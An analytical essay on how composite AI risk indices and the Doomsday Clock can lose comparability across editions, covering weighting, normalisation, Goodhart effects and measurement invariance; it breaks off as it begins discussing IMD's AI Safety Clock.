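# Do composite risk indicators and index scores for AI keep their meaning over time?

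## How a composite score is built and how its meaning can shift

A composite indicator, or index, is a single score that combines several measurements or judgments under some rule. University league tables, for example, combine research output, teaching and reputation into one position. In recent years, research groups and institutes have built such indices for artificial intelligence. Some grade AI companies on how responsibly they behave or how much they disclose. Others score how dangerous the technology has become, or combine results from many tests into one estimate of a model's capability. The result may be a percentage, a letter grade (as in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index) or a time on a clock face (as in the Doomsday Clock).

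An indicator is an item that goes into the score, such as a yes/no question about whether a company publishes its test results. The construct is what the index is supposed to measure, such as transparency or catastrophic risk. Most publishers release their index in editions, and readers compare scores across them. A fall from 60 last year to 50 this year is evidence that a company got worse only if the score meant the same thing both times, which depends on choices the publisher made well before any score appeared.

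The standard guide to those choices is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Index builders still start from it. For example, *Maritime Connectivity Vulnerability Index* (2026), which covers countries' shipping links, treats it as the foundational framework. The handbook deals with indices that compare countries, but its steps also apply to indices of companies and AI models. It gives advice on comparison over time only for particular steps, and the OECD lists the time dimension among the topics that future versions should treat more fully.

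### From a construct to a published number

Building a composite score starts with defining what it is meant to measure. The OECD warns that "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured" and gives the example of an innovation index that adds research spending, an input, to the number of new products, an output. If the index is meant to measure how well a country innovates, it should include only the products. Designers of an index of AI companies' safety face much the same choice between counting safety staff and counting accidents.

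The publisher then chooses the indicators. Data on what it wants to measure are often unavailable, so it uses a proxy, such as the number of employees who have access to a computer instead of the number who use one. Many later problems start here, because the relationship between a proxy and what it stands for can change even when nobody changes the index.

The publisher of an index needs a rule for missing answers. Suppose a company answers eight of ten questions, six of them with a yes. It scores 60 if blanks count as a no, and 75 if the publisher excludes them. Blanks are often not random. The OECD gives the example of high-income households, which are less likely to report their income, and no statistical test can detect that kind of pattern. A company may well leave a question blank for a similar reason, because the answer would be awkward to report.

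Indicators in different units need a common scale before anyone can combine them. A frequent choice is min-max normalisation, which turns the lowest value into 0 and the highest into 1:

$$I = \frac{x - \min}{\max - \min}$$

How well scores compare across years depends a good deal on where the two ends of the scale come from. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) notes that a fixed scale helps readers compare repeated waves of the same index. If the publisher takes the ends from each year's field instead, a company's score depends on its competitors. A raw value of 40 becomes 0.5 in a field running from 0 to 80, but 0.4 if the field runs from 0 to 100 the next year. Standardising, which means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, has the same problem if both come from the current year. A publisher can also take the ends from all years together, but then a new extreme value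 shifts the whole scale, and the OECD says the publisher must recalculate the old scores to keep them comparable.

Even the unit of measurement can determine whether an index rises or falls. The OECD constructs a toy index of temperature and humidity that divides each country's value by the highest one and averages the two results. Between 2003 and 2004, one country's index rises slightly with temperature in Celsius (0.94872 to 0.94875) but falls slightly with the same temperatures in Fahrenheit (0.96477 to 0.96452).

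The publisher then gives each indicator a weight, which sets how much it counts. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever technique produces them, and *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* (2020) raises the suspicion that they are often strongly biased by the values of whoever chooses them. Most publishers avoid the argument by using equal weights, but the number of questions on a topic then determines how much that topic counts. If an index has 20 questions on data and five on accidents, weighting each question equally makes data count four times as much as accidents. Adding five more questions on accidents raises their share from 20 to 33 percent, though the publisher can truthfully report that every question still counts the same.

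According to the OECD, whether an index's weights should stay fixed from one edition to the next depends on its purpose. Fixed weights suit tracking a set of variables over the years, but the weights have to change if the index is meant to define best practice or set priorities. Publishers of AI indices tend to want both, and these purposes conflict.

The form in which an aggregated score is published also affects its meaning. If a B begins at 70, a company that rises from 69 to 71 gains a grade, while one that rises from 71 to 79 keeps the same grade. The OECD recommends publishing uncertainty bounds around the scores and enough detail for readers to break the composite down into its components.

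### Adding, multiplying or taking the worst

By far the most common rule is the weighted arithmetic mean. With normalised indicators $I_1, \dots, I_n$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that sum to 1, the score is

$$\text{arithmetic} = \sum_i w_i I_i$$

The weighted geometric mean multiplies instead of adding:

$$\text{geometric} = \prod_i I_i^{\,w_i}$$

A publisher can also ignore the weights and report only the worst component, $\min_i I_i$. The table applies all of these methods, with equal weights, to companies with four components each.

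| Component scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Worst component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 90, 90, 90, 10 | 70 | 52 | 10 |
| 90, 90, 90, 20 | 72.5 | 62 | 20 |
| 100, 90, 90, 10 | 72.5 | 53 | 10 |

Under the arithmetic mean, the company with one terrible component ties with the company that is decent at everything. This is called compensability, which means that a high score on one component can offset a low score on another. The geometric mean allows this only in part (and a component of exactly 0 makes the whole score 0), while the worst-component rule doesn't allow it at all.

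The bottom two rows show how the choice of mean changes a company's incentives. Ten extra points raise the arithmetic mean by the same amount on any component. They raise the geometric mean by almost ten if the company earns them on its bad component, but by barely more than one on a good component. The OECD makes the same point by comparing a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 with another that scores 6 four times. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The OECD observes that countries with some very low scores would prefer the arithmetic mean.

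The right rule depends on what the index measures. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) argues against a plain average for human wellbeing because income does not fully make up for bad health or isolation. The arithmetic mean also assumes that the trade-off between any two indicators stays the same whatever the values of the others. The OECD's handbook gives a counterexample from ecology, where sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and ozone together harm plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. For an index of catastrophic risk, where one failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe, letting good scores fully offset bad ones looks hard to defend. But scoring by the worst component also has a drawback, since a company can fix three problems out of four without changing its score. And because a new component can lower the minimum but never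 raise it, widening the index's coverage tends to lower its scores over time.

### Why a score can move while its subject stands still

A company's score, or the average for the industry, can change for quite different reasons even if the company does exactly what it did last year. Saturation causes the reverse problem by hiding a change that did happen.

| What differs between editions | Example |
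|---|---|
| New indicators | A company met 6 of 10; the publisher adds five that it does not meet, and 60 becomes 40 |
| Stricter definitions | "Has a safety policy" becomes "has a safety policy with numerical thresholds", and a yes turns into a no |
| New weights | Components of 80 and 40 give 60 at equal weights and 50 at weights of ¼ and ¾ |
| Different companies | Five companies average 60; two newcomers at 20 pull the average down to 49 |
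| Different scorers | A new panel gives a 3 for conduct that the old panel rated 2 |
| Different evidence | The publisher starts sending out a questionnaire, and long-standing practices come to light |
| Saturation | Subjects already score near the maximum, and further progress hardly registers |
| Behaviour aimed at the score | A company publishes the document that earns the point and otherwise carries on as before |

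A careful reader can find new indicators, definitions and weights in the publisher's methodology. Changes in scorers and evidence are harder to detect, because they can happen while an index's list of questions stays the same. Tests of AI agents have a similar problem. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CurveShift* that testers usually run newer models in newer harnesses, so nobody can tell from the scores alone which of the two improved.

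The same paper is useful on saturation. It starts from the Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing, in which the chance $p$ of success depends only on the gap between ability $\theta$ and difficulty $b$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - b$$

If a model's ability rises by one unit, its success rate on a task it used to solve half the time rises to 73 percent, but on a task it used to solve 95 percent of the time, the rate rises only to 98 percent. The same gain in ability therefore produces a much smaller change on the easier task. Someone who compares raw success rates over several years will see progress shift towards hard tasks and may conclude that AI has begun to improve in a new way. Meng and colleagues tested this explanation on data from METR, an organisation that rates AI agents by how long their tasks take human experts, and found that a single rising ability reproduces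 most of the pattern.

### Behaviour aimed at the score

The last row of the table is known as Goodhart's law. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had, until then, tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed a law that a pattern that has held in the data so far "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it to control the outcome. Goodhart reprinted the paper, which was about British monetary policy, in 1984 as *Problems of Monetary Management*. The version most people quote is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it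 ceases to be a good measure."

In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the law, which people now cite almost as a theorem, was a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. It is therefore a reason to check whether an index has lost its meaning, but it doesn't prove that any particular index has. Goodhart also describes an incentive that the slogan leaves out. The people under control adjust their conduct to meet the target, but the authority that set the target also wants a success and may overlook manipulation to get one. An index publisher who hopes to report that companies are improving has a similar incentive.

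Applied to indices, the Goodhart effect is the weakening of a measure's link to its construct once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. If a company embarrassed by a disclosure index responds by disclosing more, its higher score is accurate, because the index measures disclosure directly. The link weakens when an index relies on a proxy. Suppose only careful companies used to have a written safety policy, so that having one was decent evidence of care. Once every company writes one to earn the point, the point carries little information, even though the question, scoring and weight have not changed, so freezing an index does not guarantee that its meaning stays the same.

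### A new construct or a better measurement

Some changes between editions are improvements and shouldn't be held against the publisher. Organisational researchers have faced the problem of separating real change from changes in how people give ratings, in questionnaires that employees fill in before and after a training programme. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) uses a distinction between three kinds of change that Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager drew in 1976. Alpha change is a real change in conduct, measured with the same question and scale. Beta change is a shift in the respondent's internal scale, so that the same conduct gets a 2 before the programme and a 3 after it. Gamma change is a change in how the respondent understands what is being rated. If "peer leadership" meant one thing to the respondent in January and another in June,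 comparing the two ratings is close to meaningless.

New editions of an index can go wrong in the same ways. For example, a transparency index might include a question on whether a company discloses its training data. If scorers used to accept the company's word and now check the disclosure itself, the index still measures transparency, with fewer errors. But if the publisher adds a question on whether the company obtained the data lawfully, the index has undergone scope drift, because part of the score then measures something other than transparency under the same name and on the same scale.

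One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine a company about which the scorers already knew everything. Its score would change if they measured a new construct or set a higher bar for the same one, but better measurement would not change it because there would be no error to remove.

Some revisions fall between an improvement in measurement and a change of construct. A broad construct such as "catastrophic risk" includes hazards that nobody had thought of when the first edition came out, and adding one can fit the definition while changing most of what determines the score. A publisher who wrote down the definition at the start can at least argue that the addition fits it. After an improvement in measurement, the publisher can correct old scores by going back to the old evidence, but after a change of construct, doing so only gives the old year's score on the new construct, and the index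 no longer measures the original one.

### Measurement invariance

The technical name for a score that keeps its meaning is measurement invariance. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, worked out the idea with tests for jobs and university places in mind. Take two people from different groups who have the same amount of whatever the test is for. The test is invariant if they have the same chance of getting any given score. In symbols, with $X$ for the observed score, $W$ for the construct and $G$ for the group:

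$$P(X \mid W, G) = P(X \mid W)$$

The same condition applies when comparing two editions of an index instead of two groups. Average scores can rise or fall between editions, but a given degree of transparency must earn the same score in both.

In a simple linear model, each indicator is $x = \tau + \lambda W + e$, with a starting level $\tau$, a slope $\lambda$ and random error $e$. If $\tau$ differs between editions, everybody gains or loses the same number of points. If $\lambda$ differs, the scale has stretched or shrunk, so strong performers are affected differently from weak ones. Strict invariance, which Meredith argued is necessary for fairness in hiring and admissions, requires the same $\tau$, $\lambda$ and amount of error. Wu, Li and Zumbo treat it as a precondition for comparing any groups, including the same respondents at different times, and warn that comparability "should never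 be naively assumed".

Testing for invariance takes data, and company indices have little of it. The OECD advises against multivariate statistics when the sample is small compared with the number of indicators, as it is in an index that scores seven companies on dozens of questions. More data are available for AI models. Meng and colleagues had results for 66 models on 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that needs no harness. Models released after September 2024 solved roughly 25 percent of the hard problems, compared with the 18 percent or so predicted from their results on easier ones. So a single ability score is not quite invariant between older and newer models, at least for competitive programming, though it departs from invariance much less than the raw success rates had suggested.

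### A worked example: one company and two lists

An imaginary index has ten equally weighted yes/no indicators. In edition 1, a company meets six of them and scores 60. For edition 2, the publisher keeps five of the indicators and replaces the other five. The company met four of the retained indicators in edition 1 and still meets them, but it meets only one of the new ones, so it scores 50.

The publisher still has the evidence from edition 1 and rescores it against the new list, a procedure known as back-scoring. At the time of edition 1, the company met four of the retained indicators and none of the new ones, so its back-scored result is 40.

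| | Kept (of 5) | Dropped (of 5) | New (of 5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edition 1 as published | 4 | 2 | – | 60 |
| Edition 1 evidence on the new list | 4 | – | 0 | 40 |
| Edition 2 as published | 4 | – | 1 | 50 |

The headline score fell by 10 points, but on the new list the company's score rose by 10, from 40 to 50. Changing the list lowered the score by 20 points, and the company's gain offset 10 of them.

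Many readers would rather have a continuous series on the original scale, which requires the publisher to link the editions. Additive linking adds 20 to the latest score of 50, because the new list lowered the edition 1 score by 20 points, and gives 70. Ratio linking multiplies 50 by 1.5, because the edition 1 score was one and a half times as high on the old list, and gives 75. Both rules turn edition 1's 40 back into 60, but they give different results for every other score. A company with 0 on the new list gets 20 under additive linking and 0 under ratio linking, and a company with 90 gets 110 or 135, both above the scale's maximum of 100.

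This company's record can't show whether to add a constant or rescale, because any number of lines run through a single point. Bedeian and colleagues faced the equivalent choice with questionnaires. Their method fits a line to a respondent's earlier and later ratings of an ideal state of affairs, across many items. A slope of 1 with a non-zero intercept means that the scale has moved by a constant, which is the additive case; any other slope calls for rescaling. An index publisher could do something similar by scoring many companies on both lists to get evidence for one rule over the other. With only a handful of companies, the choice remains largely a matter of convention.

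Nobody checked the five dropped indicators in edition 2, so neither 70 nor 75 is a measurement, and the company's true score on the old list could be anything from 40 to 90. It would be 60 if nothing changed on those five indicators, and it cannot be 75 because ten yes/no questions produce only multiples of ten. On the five indicators that both editions share, the company scored four out of five both times.

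The rise of 10 is the best supported of these figures, and it depends on the 0 in the middle row of the table. That 0 may mean that the company did none of the five new things at the time of edition 1, or only that nobody had asked. If the company already met the indicator it now gets credit for, but the old files don't record it, the correct back-score is 50 and the company has not improved.

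## The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock is the best-known composite judgment of catastrophic risk. Each January the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a non-profit magazine in Chicago, announces how close the world is to midnight, which stands for catastrophe. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, founded the magazine in 1945. On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin announced a setting of 85 seconds to midnight, the closest so far, and gave artificial intelligence among its reasons. The clock has no fixed list of questions, weights or formula. The publisher in the example above could go back to its ten questions and old evidence, but anyone comparing two years of the clock has only the times and the reasons published with them. The business school IMD publishes a clock about AI alone, modelled on the Bulletin's.

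### From a cover drawing to a panel's verdict

In 1947 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists changed from a newsletter into a magazine and needed a cover. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock with its hands at seven minutes to midnight. She chose seven without any analysis, because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. For the first two years nobody planned to move the hands, the magazine's long-time editor John Mecklin told the Santa Barbara Independent. Then the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, and Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor at the time, moved the minute hand from seven minutes to midnight to three. Every later setting depends on Langsdorf's original choice, because whoever sets the Clock starts from its current time.

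Until his death in 1973, Rabinowitch made every decision about the hand after talking to scientists and officials in many countries. Accounts differ on who took over. In The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's chief executive, recalls that the Science and Security Board did so in 1973. The Bulletin's timeline names the board of directors instead, which fits what Kennette Benedict, who became executive director in 2005, told Mecklin (2025) in *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin*. Benedict restructured the board in 2008 so that one body handled money and communications and another, the Science and Security Board, decided where to set the hand. The Clock has therefore been set by an editor, a board of directors and a panel of specialists.

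The panel now has 18 members under Daniel Holz, a professor at the University of Chicago, according to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*. It meets twice a year, according to a Bulletin FAQ reprinted by Sam Heydt (2022), and consults a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. Lawrence Krauss, who chaired the sponsors in 2018, said in The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?* that members look into each threat, argue at great length and converge on a number, which he called "frankly arbitrary". According to Bronson, they judge whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in prior years. The Bulletin publishes the time they agree on, and its 2026 statement gives no range, vote or dissent.

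### What midnight has covered

At first, midnight meant nuclear war. When Rabinowitch moved the hand to two minutes to midnight in 1953, the Bulletin warned that "from Moscow to Chicago, atomic explosions will strike midnight for Western civilization." By 1980, the Clock had begun to cover other threats. When the Bulletin moved the hand from nine minutes to seven that year, it cited stalled arms talks, but also crises of resources and a drift toward disaster "in almost all realms of social activity."

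In 2007 the board formally widened the Clock to take account of climate change and of rapid developments in the life sciences and other emerging technologies. Some board members and the *Chicago Tribune* objected that this would dilute the Bulletin's mission, and Mecklin, who joined the magazine in 2011, remembers colleagues still arguing about it. Benedict answered that the founders had cared about all sorts of dangerous technologies. Rabinowitch had indeed written that other dangerous technologies would follow the bomb out of the "Pandora's box of modern science", and the magazine ran a cover story on global warming in 1978.

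That is a good argument about the magazine but a weaker one about the Clock. If the Clock had always measured the risk of catastrophe from any human technology, its hands should have responded to climate change at some point in the three decades after that cover story. But the reasons the Bulletin gave for moving them between 1981 and 2002 are almost entirely about nuclear weapons and relations between the countries that have them.

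In January 2007, the board lengthened the list of threats the Clock covers and also moved the hand from seven to five minutes to midnight. North Korea had just tested a nuclear weapon, so the move presumably reflected both events and the longer list. The board published only one setting, but a second one for nuclear danger alone would have let readers separate the two effects, much as back-scoring does for an index with questions.

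AI entered the Doomsday Clock's areas of concern through a change of label. In Salon's *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that* (2026), Mecklin explains that biotechnology, which in 2007 mainly meant biological warfare, later became part of "disruptive technologies", a "grab bag" that also includes AI and some nanotechnology. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018) covered nuclear risk, climate change and emerging technologies, with nuclear weapons as the main focus. The *2019 Clock Statement* added a "qualitative change in information warfare". The Bulletin's *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (2025) listed biological threats separately from nuclear weapons, the climate and disruptive technologies "like artificial intelligence". In 2026 the board added the rise of nationalistic autocracy, which it considers a "threat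 accelerant" rather than an existential threat in itself.

The meaning of midnight has become less clear. The headline of the 2025 press release puts the clock closer than ever to "human extinction". In the *Salon* interview, Mecklin takes midnight to mean the end of civilisation, though a few humans might survive a full nuclear war. Someone who thinks climate change could wreck civilisation but not kill everybody would set the clock quite differently under these two definitions.

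The table gives the main readings. Each change is from the setting before it, which is not always the row above.

| Year | Time to midnight | Change | Main reasons the Bulletin gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | – | None; the position suited the cover |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | 4 minutes closer | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | 1 minute closer | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
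| 1960 | 7 minutes | 5 minutes back | Superpowers avoid direct confrontation |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | 5 minutes back | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | 7 minutes back | End of the Cold War, deep arms cuts |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | 2 minutes closer | North Korean test; climate joins the list |
| 2010 | 6 minutes | 1 minute back | Arms talks and the Copenhagen climate conference |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | 30 seconds closer | Nuclear danger, climate, disinformation |
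| 2020 | 100 seconds | 20 seconds closer | Nuclear danger, climate, information warfare |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | 10 seconds closer | Largely the war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | 1 second closer | Leaders failed to change course |
| 27 January 2026 | 85 seconds | 4 seconds closer | Great-power rivalry, failure of leadership |

The Bulletin used a half minute in 2017 and first gave the clock's reading in seconds in 2020. The Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026) attributes the switch to a wish to address rapid global changes.

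### Three comparisons

The 2026 setting is 35 seconds closer to midnight than the 1953 setting, but the two reflect different judgments. In 1953 one editor judged nuclear danger, while in 2026 a group of 18 people judged nuclear danger, the climate, biology, AI and world politics. The Clock could therefore be closer to midnight now even if nuclear danger were lower than in 1953. The Bulletin still encourages people to compare the settings. Its 2026 statement calls the new time the closest the Clock has ever been to catastrophe. In 2020 the board went further and wrote that the international security situation was more dangerous than ever, "even at the height of the Cold War".

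AI and engineered pathogens posed almost no danger in 1953, so scoring that year on the longer 2026 list would probably still have put the clock at about two minutes. The longer list therefore does little to prevent a comparison of the total danger from technology in the two years. The change of scorers is a bigger problem. Nobody knows how today's panel would have scored the first hydrogen bombs, or whether Rabinowitch would have set the clock at 85 seconds or five minutes in 2026. The panel could at least try to answer the first question by using the archives to set a time for 1953.

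Counting weapons doesn't settle the matter either. In 1995, when the Clock stood at 14 minutes to midnight, the world had more than 40,000 nuclear weapons; *Salon* puts the number in 2026 at about 12,187. Mecklin sees the main danger in miscalculation, such as a false alarm from a country's sensors or one "small" nuclear strike that escalates. That may well be right, but it also makes the Clock's reading depend more on who is judging, because nobody can count miscalculations that haven't happened.

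Critics of the Clock most often cite the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Clock had stood at seven minutes to midnight since 1960, and Wargowski (2022), in *Deja vu and nuclear roulette*, notes that it still stood there when the Bulletin ran its guest editorial on the crisis. In 1963 it moved five minutes further from midnight. Someone with only the readings would see a calm start to the decade followed by an improvement, and would miss what the Bulletin itself calls a "near-catastrophe". The psychologist Steven Pinker has pointed out that the Clock was further from midnight during the crisis than in the far calmer year of 2007.

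UnHerd (2020) is less critical. The crisis was over within days, too quickly for the Bulletin's scientists to move the Clock, and they could not have known that Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, was arguing against starting a war. Rabinowitch gave a stronger defence. He explained that the Clock was meant to show basic changes in a continuing danger, not every rise and fall in tension between the powers. On that reading, the move from seven minutes to twelve makes sense, since the two governments signed a treaty after the crisis. But it also means that the readings do not show how dangerous the worst week was.

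Later boards have been less strict about the distinction. Bronson said in 2022 that the board had not moved the Clock when Russia invaded Ukraine because it had already factored in the rising tensions. The following January it moved the hands ten seconds, largely because of the war. The war may by then have changed the basic level of danger, and the Bulletin does argue that it eroded norms between states. Readers can't tell from the number alone whether the board was responding to an event or to a lasting change.

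The clock moved seven minutes, or 420 seconds, in 1991 and one second in 2025, but few people would say that the world changed 420 times as much in 1991. The gap is smaller but still enormous as a share of the time left, since going from ten minutes to 17 adds 70 percent and going from 90 seconds to 89 removes about 1 percent. The explanations for the moves suggest that neither board was measuring a quantity. In 1991 the directors debated "vigorously" how far back to go and, in a gesture of euphoria, chose a position outside the part of the dial that Langsdorf had drawn. In 2025 the board explained that, so close to the precipice, even a single second should count as a sign of extreme danger. Readers can learn from this that the board considered the situation very bad, but not how much worse it had become since the previous January. They can safely compare little more than the direction of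 the two moves.

### A scale with a fixed end

The size of each step towards midnight depends on how much room is left as well as on world events, because midnight is fixed and every step leaves less room for the next. After setting the Clock at two minutes to midnight in 2018, the board moved the hands closer four times by January 2026. Had it kept to the half-minute steps of 2017 and 2018, the fourth move would have reached midnight. Krauss told The New Republic in 2018 that "the real estate is shrinking" and that a more dangerous year would probably bring a smaller step. Krauss added that people want some distance left between themselves and doomsday.

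A publisher could get round this with a rule. If every equally bad year removed the same share $r$ of the remaining time, then

$$t_{\text{new}} = (1 - r)\,t_{\text{old}}$$

With $r$ at 10 percent, 100 seconds would become 90, then 81, then about 73, and the hands would never reach midnight. Readers could compare the shares across decades. The actual moves give these values:

| Move | Share of remaining time removed |
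|---|---|
| 1953 | 33% |
| 2018 | 20% |
| 2020 | 17% |
| 2023 | 10% |
| 2025 | 1.1% |
| 2026 | 4.5% |

If the board had been following such a rule, the world would have been getting worse much more slowly in 2025 and 2026 than in 2018. Nothing in its statements for those years supports that. It seems more likely that the board was making smaller moves to leave room before midnight, in which case neither the seconds nor the percentages measure how much worse things became. This resembles saturation on a test, where scores are so close to the maximum that they can no longer show much improvement.

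The fixed endpoint at midnight also makes improvement look large. To return to its 2010 setting of six minutes to midnight, the clock would have to move back 275 seconds, nearly eight times its total forward movement since 2018.

The switch to seconds made the Clock's scale finer without making the judgments behind it more precise. Krauss said in 2018 that people should not read anything into the difference between two minutes and two minutes ten seconds, and advised them to look at whether the hands had moved forward or back. The Clock moved a total of 15 seconds between January 2020 and January 2026. By Krauss's standard, the one-second move in 2025 and the four-second move in 2026 are far too small for their size to mean anything, and show only that the situation was judged to be worse. Krauss did not quite follow his own advice, since in the same interview he called it significant that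 the Clock had equalled its 1953 record.

### AI in the four-second move

*It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin's latest statement, has one paragraph devoted to AI. In it, the board writes that language models are becoming more sophisticated and are being used in critical processes despite lingering concerns about their accuracy. It objects to the United States, Russia and China building AI into their defence sectors, and to the Trump administration's revocation of an earlier executive order on AI safety. It also expects AI to greatly increase disinformation and so weaken the public debate needed to address other threats. In a separate passage on biology, the board warns that AI could help someone design pathogens against which people have no effective defence. Two of its four recommendations concern AI, one about biological threats and the other about military uses, particularly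 nuclear command.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) covers nuclear command in more detail than the statement it accompanies. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might become part of the systems that inform that decision. The Bulletin worries that people could come to depend too heavily on advice from a system whose workings they cannot inspect. The same page covers cuts to American science budgets, military rivalry in space and missile defence, so "disruptive technologies" is itself a composite. Neither text discusses an AI system that escapes human control, although Mecklin recalls that the magazine's early coverage made it a place for people who worried about a superintelligence killing everyone.

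Readers cannot tell how many of the four seconds came from AI, because the statement attributes the whole move to a "failure of leadership" that affects all the threats. AI may have contributed none of the seconds, all four, or more than four if the board thought another danger had eased. That other danger is unlikely to be nuclear, since the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026) reports that 2025 ended without any reassuring nuclear developments.

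News coverage of the 2026 setting emphasized different risks. The headline of Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) singles out unregulated AI and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules that natural controls on growth might not stop. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists expiring nuclear treaties and climate change ahead of AI and disinformation. Mecklin told Salon that the board chose 85 seconds "in significant part" because of nuclear risk. The statement is consistent with all three accounts because it gives no figure that could rule any of them out.

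The board has no published rule for weighing a worse AI outlook against a better nuclear one, and the choice of rule can determine whether the hands move forward or back. Suppose its members rated four dangers out of 100, with nuclear war at 80, climate change at 60, biological threats at 50 and AI at 40. A year later, an arms treaty lowers the nuclear rating to 70, and AI rises to 60. The hands should move forward if the board goes by the average danger, which has risen from 57.5 to 60, but back if it goes by the worst danger, which has fallen from 80 to 70. The eighteen members can agree on a time without noticing that they are using different rules.

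Even fixed weights might not help, because the board treats AI largely as worsening other threats. If AI in a warning system makes a false alarm more likely, the harm depends on how many missiles are ready to launch, so the same AI system is more dangerous in a year of nuclear tension. The OECD illustrates the same difficulty with pollutants that do more damage together than separately. Publishing a separate time for each threat beside the combined one would at least show which judgments had changed. The board could next do this in January 2027, when Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026) expects the next announcement.

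### The critics and the Bulletin's reply

Alex Barasch, writing in *Slate*, complained that the Bulletin neither explains its method nor tries to quantify it, and that keeping humanity on permanent high alert helps neither policy nor science. A setting of 85 seconds to midnight doesn't translate into a chance of catastrophe per year, so nobody can check it against events or compare it with a probability forecast. In 2016 Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that combining so many threats can induce paralysis. The Conversation's *The Doomsday Clock is still at 90 seconds to midnight* concedes that the image is powerful but recommends national risk assessments, in which governments rank threats on a quantitative scale and plan responses to the worst.

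Another objection, made by Keith Payne in *National Review* in 2010, is that the board overrates nuclear testing and formal arms control. There is some support for this in the record. Five of the eight moves away from midnight (1963, 1969, 1972, 1988 and 1991) came with arms treaties, and Bronson agrees that such agreements tend to move the Clock back. A treaty is an effort to reduce danger, so counting it as a reduction in danger risks confusing inputs with outputs, a mistake the OECD warns index builders about. However, a treaty that removes thousands of warheads is surely partly an input and partly an output.

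Critics also suspect that the hands mostly move forward. Through 1991, they moved forward seven times and back seven times. Since then, the board has moved them forward 12 times and back once, in 2010. It is impossible to tell from the readings alone whether this accurately reflects a world in which arms treaties lapsed and emissions kept rising, or a slight tendency to see each year as worse than the last. Such a tendency would accumulate because every board starts from its predecessor's time.

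The Bulletin has an interest in attracting attention. Before Benedict took the job, communications staff at the MacArthur Foundation, a large American funder, "drooled over" the Clock, and Benedict says of people who mock it that they pay attention, "and that's the main thing". Goodhart remarked on authorities that want to report success. The Bulletin has the opposite incentive, because an organisation that exists to warn people gets little coverage for announcing that things are fine. Still, the board left the hands where they were in 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2024, which it would probably not have done if it wanted only headlines.

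The Bulletin's defenders accept much of this. Mecklin told Salon that the Clock is a metaphor and "not a scientific calculation", but that it conveys the judgment of 18 leading experts to an audience in the high tens or low hundreds of millions. He asked what else explains existential risk to so many people. Holz says the Clock's purpose is to start "a global conversation". Krauss argued that governments will do nothing about dangers the public doesn't know about, and that the Bulletin also publishes the policies that would move the hands back.

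The Clock can be useful as a warning without being a measurement, so it is not necessarily a gimmick. But the Bulletin also calls it a "universally recognized indicator of the world's vulnerability", and the phrase "closest ever" treats its settings as measurements that can be compared across 79 years. If the time is only a metaphor, the Bulletin cannot also use it to show that 2026 is more dangerous than 1953. It would have to support that claim with the evidence in its statements, and readers who want to know whether AI risk has grown would do better to start with that evidence too.

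It is unclear whether the warning works. A search found no studies that compare the readings with expert estimates of risk, surveys of public concern or later policy. Mecklin's audience figures show that the announcement reaches people, but not whether those people worry more afterwards or whether any government has acted differently because of it.

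## The IMD AI Safety Clock

In September 2024 IMD, a business school in Lausanne, launched the AI Safety Clock, which covers only artificial intelligence. It started at 29 minutes to midnight and had reached 18 by March 2026. Michael Wade, a professor of strategy who directs IMD's centre for digital and AI transformation, introduced the clock and writes its updates with Konstantinos Trantopoulos, a research fellow. IMD has no connection with the Bulletin, as Gizmodo pointed out in an article asking people to stop making "inscrutable" doomsday clocks. A clock for one danger should at least be easier to interpret than a clock for several, because good news elsewhere, such as an arms treaty, cannot offset a bad year for AI.

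### What midnight stands for

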